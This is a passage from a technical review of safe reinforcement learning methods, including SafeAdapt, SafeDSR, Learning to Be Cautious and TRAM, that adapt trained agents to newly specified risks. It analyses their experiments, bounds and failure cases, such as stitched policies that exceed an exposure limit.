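On the larger lake, the restriction prevented some agents from learning the new task. (An average of 0.88 is consistent with seven successes in eight runs, although the researchers describe ten runs.) In Frozen Lake, the agent also observes which task it is in, so the network can keep separate behavior for each.

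In a second test, the agent collected good apples and avoided poisoned ones, without being told which task it was in. The baselines would have chosen an unsafe action in about 7% of the states where one existed, but they never reached those states in their runs, so the certificate made no difference to runs of the old task. SafeAdapt matched unrestricted training on the new task.

The method needs a list of every state with an unsafe action, and the interval calculation becomes more pessimistic as networks grow. Anisimov and colleagues leave continuous tasks to future work.

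### Relearning only the costs

Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler (2026), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations*, use the successor features that Gimelfarb and colleagues used for new goals. Their agent, SafeDSR, has one set of weights for the reward, $w_r$, and another for the cost, $w_c$. With $\psi(s,a)$ for the expected feature totals, it chooses the action with the highest

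$$\psi(s,a)^\top w_r - \lambda\,\psi(s,a)^\top w_c.$$

When the costs change, the agent can refit $w_c$ to examples of the new costs and keep everything else.

This works less well when the new penalties require very different behaviour, because $\psi$ describes what happens if the agent follows its old policy after the current action. Suppose a robot following the old policy from the side street would turn round and head for the crossing. The totals for entering the side street then include the crossing too. Raising the penalty for the crossing makes both routes look worse, so the robot may have no reason to switch. Girstl and colleagues say that retraining the whole network is generally necessary when the policy changes too much.

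They tested SafeDSR in a maze of one to three rooms, with ten training runs of 500,000 steps. Each step in a forbidden area had a cost of 1, and the budget was 5 per episode. They mainly counted the training episodes in which the agent reached the goal within the budget. Their own baseline, SafeDQN, learns a single value for reward minus weighted cost.

| Method | One room | Two rooms | Three rooms |
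| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 |
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0.2 |
| Best of the other 11 methods | 6,899 | 9 | 0 |

These are averages over the middle half of the runs. In the three-room maze, SafeDSR's average cost at the end of training was 5.8, slightly over the budget, and the mean over all ten runs was 26. The researchers tuned SafeDSR for this work and ran the 11 published methods with default settings. They suspect that many of those methods explored too little, whereas SafeDSR took a random action a quarter of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would compare after equal tuning.

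The more relevant test changed the forbidden area after training from a diamond to one of two new shapes. One was a large square, which left less room to pass, and the other was the diamond's inverse, which forced the agent through places it had learned to avoid. The researchers first refitted only the reward and cost weights, then adjusted $\lambda$, then trained the whole network for another 100,000 updates.

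Refitting the weights was enough for the agent to redirect its paths around the square, and it also found a way through the inverted diamond. Further training had mixed effects there, and sometimes made the agent worse if its features came only from its own experience. Such an agent had seldom visited the old forbidden area, so its features for that area were poor. Agents that had first learned features from random positions across the whole maze tended to improve.

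The researchers show these results mainly as drawings of the agent's paths, because rewards aren't comparable between easy and hard maps. They give no guarantee that the adapted agent meets its budget. They also note that successor features are hard to learn in complex environments, and that this version can't handle continuous actions such as steering.

### Caution when nobody specifies the danger

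The previous methods need someone to supply a cost or a label. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2025) derives caution from the agent's uncertainty about the reward. The method trains an ensemble, a group of networks that each learn to predict the reward from the same data. The networks tend to agree in familiar situations and disagree in new ones.

In an earlier version, *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), the agent uses this disagreement by repeatedly drawing $N$ reward functions from the ensemble and improving its policy under the $k$ that are worst for it. Suppose the delivery robot can wait, which all three networks value at 9, or enter an unfamiliar street, which they value at 6, 11 and 13. The street has the higher average, 10. But with $k=1$ and $N=2$, the robot scores the street by the lower of two random draws, which averages $76/9$, or about 8.4,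 so it waits.

This resembles CVaR at level $k/N$, with possible reward functions in place of episodes. The algorithm approximately optimises this measure under the distribution over reward functions that the ensemble represents. The policy is therefore only as cautious as that distribution justifies, and if all the networks share an error, the policy reflects it.

The researchers designed a sequence of tasks in which the cautious choice becomes less and less obvious. Their agent behaved cautiously in all of them without task-specific safety settings.

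### Three changes after training

An operator might lower a limit, declare a new area dangerous or find that the robot moves differently. The table shows how far the experiments on each method cover these changes.

| Method | Lower limit on a known cost | Area with no cost in training | Changed movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SCARED | Worked within the trained range | Worked for obstacles in new places, once the agent received the costs | Not tried |
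| SafeAdapt | No adjustable limit | New holes tried, but only with further training and no certificate for them | Not tried |
| SafeDSR | Not tried; the budget was always 5 | Worked after the agent relearned the costs | Not tried |
| *Learning to Be Cautious* | No cost limit | Worked in unfamiliar situations, without any cost | Outside the method, which models uncertainty about rewards |

SCARED handles a lower limit most directly, because the operator only has to enter a new number. However, the smallest budget for the grid was 1, so a budget of 0, which allows no steps on obstacles, is outside the tested range. An agent that finds obstacles only by stepping on them could hardly stay within that budget. For SafeDSR, a lower limit has no immediate effect, because the action rule above doesn't contain it. The robot changes its behaviour only as $\lambda$ rises over later episodes.

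A robot trained like SCARED has no map input, so when the operator declares the crossing dangerous, the robot must enter it at least once and receive a cost there to learn about the change. SafeDSR could instead learn from records of old trips if the operator adds the new cost to them. But if its features don't distinguish the crossing from the corridor, no choice of weights can assign the new cost to the crossing alone.

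SafeAdapt would need new labels. Under those labels, a policy that takes the direct route fails the test, so no certified region exists around it. A policy that takes the detour could pass, and the operator could calculate a new region for it without retraining.

The agent from *Learning to Be Cautious* would keep using the crossing even though the operator has reconsidered it. The agent is cautious in places it doesn't know, but it has been to the crossing many times and always received a reward of 1, so its networks predict similar rewards there.

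None of these experiments changed how the agent moves. If the floor became slippery, an action that SafeAdapt's designer labelled safe could lead into a hole, and the certificate would not reveal it. SafeDSR's feature totals would describe trips the agent no longer makes. SCARED might adapt, because its history shows where each action led, but its training did not include such changes. Moeini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an in-context agent trained on a four-legged robot adapted to balancing a pole, though that agent had no cost limit.

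The remaining budget would still be correct on a slippery floor, because the robot subtracts the costs it actually incurs. But a robot that plans to brake with one unit left may slide through three more squares of the forbidden area before it stops.

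## Applying a newly specified risk to frozen policies

An operator who can't wait for further training has to rely on behaviour that existing policies have already learned. Chehade and colleagues designed TRAM (test-time risk adaptation via mixture of agents) for this situation. It keeps a library of source policies that learned related tasks. When the operator specifies a new risk, TRAM scores the source policies under that risk, and the agent uses the scores to choose its actions, without any change to the policies' parameters.

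TRAM first appeared in 2024 under the name CAT and has been revised since. *Test Time Risk Adaption with Mixture of Agents*, the version listed for NeurIPS 2025, states in its abstract that TRAM consistently outperforms existing baselines. The current version describes the method as a tractable substitute for the full problem and states that it does not exactly optimise the risk of the stitched policy.

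### A score for every source and action

For source $j$, state $s$ and action $a$, the score is

$$S_j(s,a) = Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a) - c\,\rho(d^{\pi_j}).$$

The first term is the mean return, under the new task's reward, of an agent that takes $a$ in $s$ and then follows source $j$. The second is the penalty weight times the risk of that source's occupancy. TRAM works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the designer estimates each source's occupancy and stores it. In a small grid, a system of linear equations gives the exact answer. For a robot, the designer counts discounted visits in recorded episodes.
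2. When the operator specifies a risk, the program calculates it once for each stored occupancy.
3. In every state the agent visits, it evaluates the new return for each source and action. Successor features make this a dot product, but simulated episodes or a learned value network would also do.
4. The agent subtracts $c$ times the stored risk and takes the action with the highest score. The operator can also have it ignore every source whose risk exceeds a limit $\delta$.

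Chehade and colleagues apply this to barrier exposure (through the log barrier), local volatility and KL divergence from a reference. They list further options, such as energy use and jerky movement. The rule uses only one number per source, so it would work with any risk one can calculate for a policy, including CVaR.

With $c = 10$ and plain exposure in place of the log barrier, the three delivery routes have these scores at the start of a trip.

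| Route | Exposure to the crossing | Local volatility | KL from the detour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 7 | 10 | minus infinity |
| Detour | 8 | 1.6 | 8 |
| Gamble | 10 | 6.4 | 9.8 |

The direct route ranks first under local volatility, while the gamble ranks first under the other two risks because neither depends on the gamble's bad trips.

Gimelfarb and colleagues deducted a variance that depended on the current state and action. For each source, TRAM deducts the same amount in every state, which is quick but can lead to odd choices. Suppose the gamble is closed and the robot starts a trip just past the crossing. The three remaining steps on the direct route are worth 3, the detour is worth 2, and neither involves any danger. The direct route still loses $10 \times 0.3 = 3$ points for a crossing the robot has already passed, so it scores 0 and the robot takes the detour.

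The opposite error is more serious. A source that never uses the crossing when it starts from the depot has a stored exposure of 0, even if it would use the crossing from another street.

### Sources that learned without a risk penalty

Chehade and colleagues recommend training the source policies for expected return alone. If a designer guesses a risk in advance and penalises it, the sources may all learn similar cautious behaviour. The library then lacks routes that would have been useful under a different risk.

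They support this with a theorem about the lowest-risk mixture of sources that meets a minimum return, under a given risk measure. The available mixtures form the convex hull of the sources' occupancies. Expanding the hull only adds choices, so it can't raise the lowest achievable risk. Therefore, if the risk-neutral library's hull contains the hull of every library trained with a penalty, the risk-neutral library is at least as good for every risk measure.

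The argument depends mostly on that containment, which is an assumption and fails for the delivery robot. Suppose the gamble is unavailable and the designer trains one source. The source learns the direct route without a penalty, and the detour with a large enough penalty on time at the crossing. Each library's hull is then a single point, and neither contains the other. If the operator later bans the crossing, only the cautious library has a usable route, and if the operator bans the side street instead, only the risk-neutral library does.

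Containment is also unlikely in larger tasks. On a ten-by-ten grid with four moves, the occupancy polytope can have 300 dimensions, while the hull of four sources has at most three. A cautious policy that differs from all four would lie in that hull only by coincidence. Cautious sources need not lie in the hull of the risk-neutral ones, even though they may well tend to resemble each other.

Adding a source policy never shrinks the hull, so a designer with enough storage can keep the risk-neutral policies and add some cautious ones. Chehade and colleagues name the library's coverage as a main limitation, since TRAM can't do much if all the sources are poor.

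### Gridworlds and the robot arm

The researchers first compared TRAM with ordinary successor features and with the risk-aware version by Gimelfarb and colleagues in small grids. Some grids had hazardous squares, and others had rewards that fluctuated from step to step. TRAM used barrier exposure to avoid the hazardous squares and local volatility to avoid the fluctuating rewards, while the two older methods did not avoid these dangers. In another test, TRAM took a high-reward path when it carried no risk and a safer one when it did. The older risk-aware agent was cautious both times because its source policies came from risk-averse training.

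These results follow almost directly from the definitions. In the grids with hazardous squares, only TRAM's score depended on where the hazards were. Ordinary successor features could also have avoided them if the features had recorded visits to those squares and the operator had penalized those visits in the new reward. The grids show that the scoring rule works as intended, but they provide little evidence about whether it is the best way to use a hazard map.

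The second test used the Reacher arm from the work on return variance. Four networks learned to reach different targets without regard to risk. The arm then received a new target and a danger zone. It could choose among nine torque combinations, so with four networks TRAM compared 36 scores per step. The failure rate fell from 85% with ordinary successor features to 26% with TRAM, but the arm ended slightly further from its target.

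That is a large improvement, though the arm still failed in about a quarter of the tests. The baseline transfer method had no information about the danger zone, so the comparison doesn't show how TRAM would perform against another method that did. The researchers report no error bars across independent training runs for this test.

### A barrier on the way to the goal

For a harder test, Chehade and colleagues used the easiest Goal task in Safety-Gymnasium, with the Point robot. They fixed the goal at (0.7, 0.7) and defined a dangerous circle with a radius of 0.18. The circle was centred at (0.245, 0.245), on the straight line from the origin to the goal. Every method used the same frozen sources and ran for 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps.

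Choosing among the sources by expected return alone gave a hit probability of 0.502, and TRAM reduced it to 0.209. With 1,000 episodes, the standard error of each figure is below 0.02, so the difference is not due to luck in the test episodes. The difference could still depend on which sources were in the library.

The method of Gimelfarb and colleagues did only slightly better than expected return, as expected when the barrier does not affect the return. A frozen imitation of SafeDSR, the agent of Girstl and colleagues, came close to TRAM on the CVaR of exposure but had a higher hit probability. Because it was frozen, the imitation could not adapt as SafeDSR does, by refitting its cost weights to the new barrier. A third baseline, which adjusts a penalty multiplier, more or less stopped pursuing the task, and the researchers left it out of the CVaR comparison.

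The most informative comparison is with a PPO agent that the researchers trained from scratch with a constraint on the new barrier.

| Agent | Reached the goal | Hit probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constrained PPO | 99.7% | 0.24 |
| TRAM, first setting | 63% | 0.36 |
| TRAM, second setting | 37% | 0.29 |
| TRAM, third setting | 10% | 0.086 |

PPO missed its target for hit probability, but it was safer and more successful than TRAM at TRAM's first two settings. At its third setting, TRAM was much safer than PPO but reached the goal on only one trip in ten.

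Even that advantage is doubtful, because an operator can also lower the robot's hit probability by leaving it parked on some trips, provided it starts outside the barrier. If the robot used PPO on 36% of trips and stayed parked on the rest, its hit probability would be 0.086 and it would reach the goal on 36% of all trips, compared with 10% for TRAM.

The same calculation works with TRAM's first setting. Using it on 24% of trips also gives a hit probability of 0.086, with a success rate of 15%. Using it on 81% of trips gives a hit probability of 0.29 and a success rate of 51%, while the second setting's success rate is 37%. In this test, making TRAM more cautious was a worse way to avoid the barrier than switching the robot off some of the time. If the main test had a similar trade-off, its hit probability of 0.209 probably went with a success rate between 10% and 37%.

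TRAM saves training time. PPO needed about 40 minutes of training for each new specification on a server with a 72-core processor. An operator who redraws the hazard map once a week can accept that delay, but one whose map changes every half hour cannot retrain in time. Retraining also requires permission to change a policy already in service, and a simulator or some other place where the robot can run into the barrier without harm. An operator who lacks either must use the existing policies or none at all.

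### Choosing between the replies of two language models

The last experiment used two 7-billion-parameter language models as sources, Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B. They answered prompts from Berkeley Nectar, a public dataset for modelling human preferences. A reward model scored the replies, and a KL-style penalty measured how far they departed from a safe reference model. TRAM chose the reply with the best score after the penalty.

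Choosing replies by the reward model alone necessarily produced the highest reward-model scores, but in pairwise comparisons, GPT-4 preferred TRAM's replies most of the time. The researchers see this as evidence that the penalty prevents overoptimisation of the reward model. They present the experiment as a test of whether the scoring idea extends to text, since the risk here is defined on whole replies rather than discounted occupancies.

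The paper lacks some details needed to judge this. The researchers acknowledge that they don't supply all the model identifiers, the rule for selecting prompts, the random seeds or the decoding settings. The number of candidate replies is particularly important. If each model writes one reply, TRAM chooses between only two texts, so there are few replies that a flawed reward model could overrate. If it chose among thousands, the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured would be a more likely explanation.

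GPT-4's judgments also did not directly measure safety, which the penalty was meant to improve. A reply that stays close to a good reference model may simply be better written. To show that the penalty made the replies safer, the researchers would have had to count unsafe ones.

No independent test of TRAM seems to have appeared, and the researchers haven't released their code, so for now all the evidence comes from their own experiments.

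### What the transfer bound allows

Chehade and colleagues also prove a bound on how much return an agent can lose by using TRAM. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy for the new reward when risk doesn't matter, and $\pi_T$ the stitched policy. The bound has the form

$$Q^{\pi^*}(s,a) - Q^{\pi_T}(s,a) \;\le\; \min_j \Delta_j(s,a) + 4Lc.$$

Here $\Delta_j$ is the expected discounted difference between the new reward and the reward on which source $j$ learned. Only differences along visited paths count, so a source is still a good match if the two rewards disagree only in unvisited states. $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of the risk measure. If the absolute differences between two occupancies add up to $x$, their risks differ by at most $Lx$.

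The last term comes from bounding the difference in risk between two policies. The absolute differences between two probability distributions sum to at most 2, so the risks of any two policies differ by at most $2L$. The proof uses this bound twice, first to compare the best policy's penalised value with a source's, and then to convert penalised values back into returns. Each use adds $2Lc$.

The paths that matter must include the source policy's own as well as the best policy's. In one version of the paper, the theorem counts only the best policy's paths, which isn't enough. Suppose the best plan is to turn right twice, which is worth 1 under both rewards. After the first right turn, a left turn is worth 1.01 under the source's reward and 0 under the new one, so the source turns left. An agent that relies on the source's behavior therefore values the first right turn at 0. If there is a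 side exit worth 0.1, the agent takes it and loses 0.9, even though the two rewards agree everywhere along the best path and $c$ can be 0.

The larger problem in practice is the size of $4Lc$. For plain exposure, $L$ is 1/2, because moving a share $x$ of the time into the barrier raises the exposure by $x$ and the sum of absolute differences by $2x$, so the slack is $2c$. In the Safety-Gymnasium test, a weight of $c = 10^6$ gives a slack of $2 \times 10^6$. The action values were at most about $10^5$, so the bound permits a loss about twenty times the largest value and rules out nothing.

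Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't apply to that test, because the risk TRAM stored for each source was its hit probability, which isn't a function of the occupancy. A single late entry has almost no weight in the occupancy.

A more useful floor comes from the ordinary argument for policy improvement. Subtracting the same number from every source's risk doesn't change which score is highest, so one can measure each risk from the lowest in the library, $\rho_{\min}$. If the value estimates are exact, the stitched policy then satisfies

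$$Q^{\pi_T}(s,a) \;\ge\; \max_j \Big[ Q_T^{\pi_j}(s,a) - c\,\big(\rho(d^{\pi_j}) - \rho_{\min}\big) \Big].$$

The deduction is 0 for the least risky source, so TRAM never earns less than that source, however large $c$ is. This also holds for a stored hit probability. The least risky source may hardly ever reach the goal, though.

With a very large weight $c$, the agent chooses only among the few safest sources and may follow just one. For example, if action values lie between 0 and $10^5$ and $c$ is $10^6$, a source whose hit probability is more than 0.1 above the lowest can never have the best score.

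If the dynamics change but the designer evaluates the sources under the old transition probabilities, the bound on the loss grows by $4\gamma B\delta_p/(1-\gamma)$, where $B$ is the largest action value and $\delta_p$ is the largest change in the distribution of the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta_p = 0.01$, this term is about $4B$, which again exceeds the most the agent could lose. Evaluating the sources under the new dynamics removes the term, but on a slippery floor the designer would also need new occupancies.

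### Two safe routes that combine into an unsafe one

All of these bounds apply only to the return, so the stitched policy can be riskier than any source policy.

Suppose a robot makes a ten-step trip through two corridors of five steps each. It can choose a first corridor worth 6 or 3 and a second worth 2 or 4. The corridors worth 6 and 4 each contain one dangerous step, and the operator limits exposure to 0.15.

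| Path | Return | Exposure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source A: 6, then 2 | 8 | 0.1 |
| Source B: 3, then 4 | 7 | 0.1 |
| Stitched: 6, then 4 | 10 | 0.2 |

Both sources are under the limit, so both pass the screen. At the first junction, the option with the highest value is to take the corridor worth 6 and then follow source B, for a total of 10. At the second, the agent takes the corridor worth 4. The result is over the limit, although TRAM used only sources that respect it.

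No penalty weight prevents this, because the two sources have the same stored exposure. TRAM deducts the same amount from both scores, so their order doesn't change. With the log barrier, each source has a penalty of about 3. The stitched path's penalty is infinite, but TRAM never calculates it. Source B's values alone would send the robot down the same path, because the agent takes the action with the highest value rather than the action B would have taken.

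For plain exposure, a designer can avoid the problem by subtracting a penalty for each dangerous step from the new reward. With a penalty of 2.5 per dangerous step, the corridor worth 6 drops to 3.5, which still exceeds the alternative worth 3, but the corridor worth 4 drops to 1.5, which falls below the alternative worth 2. The robot therefore takes 6 and then 2, the best single path within the limit. This works because the values now include future exposure, which has to be estimated from every state. The method doesn't carry over directly to the log barrier, the KL divergence or local volatility, because none of these is a sum of penalties for single steps.

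Chehade and colleagues are aware of the problem and offer a way to measure it. Let $\omega_j$ be the share of discounted time in which TRAM acts on source $j$'s score. They compare the stitched policy's occupancy with the corresponding mixture of the sources:

$$\varepsilon = \Big\| d^{\pi_T} - \sum_j \omega_j d^{\pi_j} \Big\|_1, \qquad \rho(d^{\pi_T}) \le \sum_j \omega_j\,\rho(d^{\pi_j}) + L\varepsilon.$$

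The proof has two steps. First, the stitched policy's risk differs from the mixture's by at most $L\varepsilon$, by the definition of $L$. Second, if the risk is convex, the mixture's risk is at most the weighted average of the sources' risks.

In the corridor example, $\varepsilon$ is 1, whichever source gets the credit at each junction. The bound is therefore $0.1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$, which is correct but far above the true exposure of 0.2. The operator can still treat a large $\varepsilon$ as a warning that the stored risks may be wrong.

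However, the operator has to run the stitched policy to estimate $\varepsilon$, and could count the dangerous steps directly by recording where the robot goes. A new risk changes the scores and therefore the stitched policy, so an old estimate of $\varepsilon$ can't replace new runs. The researchers add that a certificate would need bounds on the errors in the estimated risks and occupancies.

A cautious operator could therefore try the stitched policy in a simulator first, and fall back on a single source if the measured risk is too high. A source's stored risk is correct when the robot takes that source's actions from start to finish. In the example, falling back on source A lowers the return from 10 to 8.

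For local volatility, the bound fails even when $\varepsilon$ is 0, because local volatility is concave and the second step of the proof needs convexity. For example, the sources could be the two earlier routes, one with a reward of 1 on every step and the other with a reward of 0. If the stitched policy's occupancy is an even mixture of theirs, the bound is 0 but the true volatility is 0.25.

The designer can easily close this gap by calculating a mixture's extra volatility from the sources' mean rewards, which follow from the stored occupancies.
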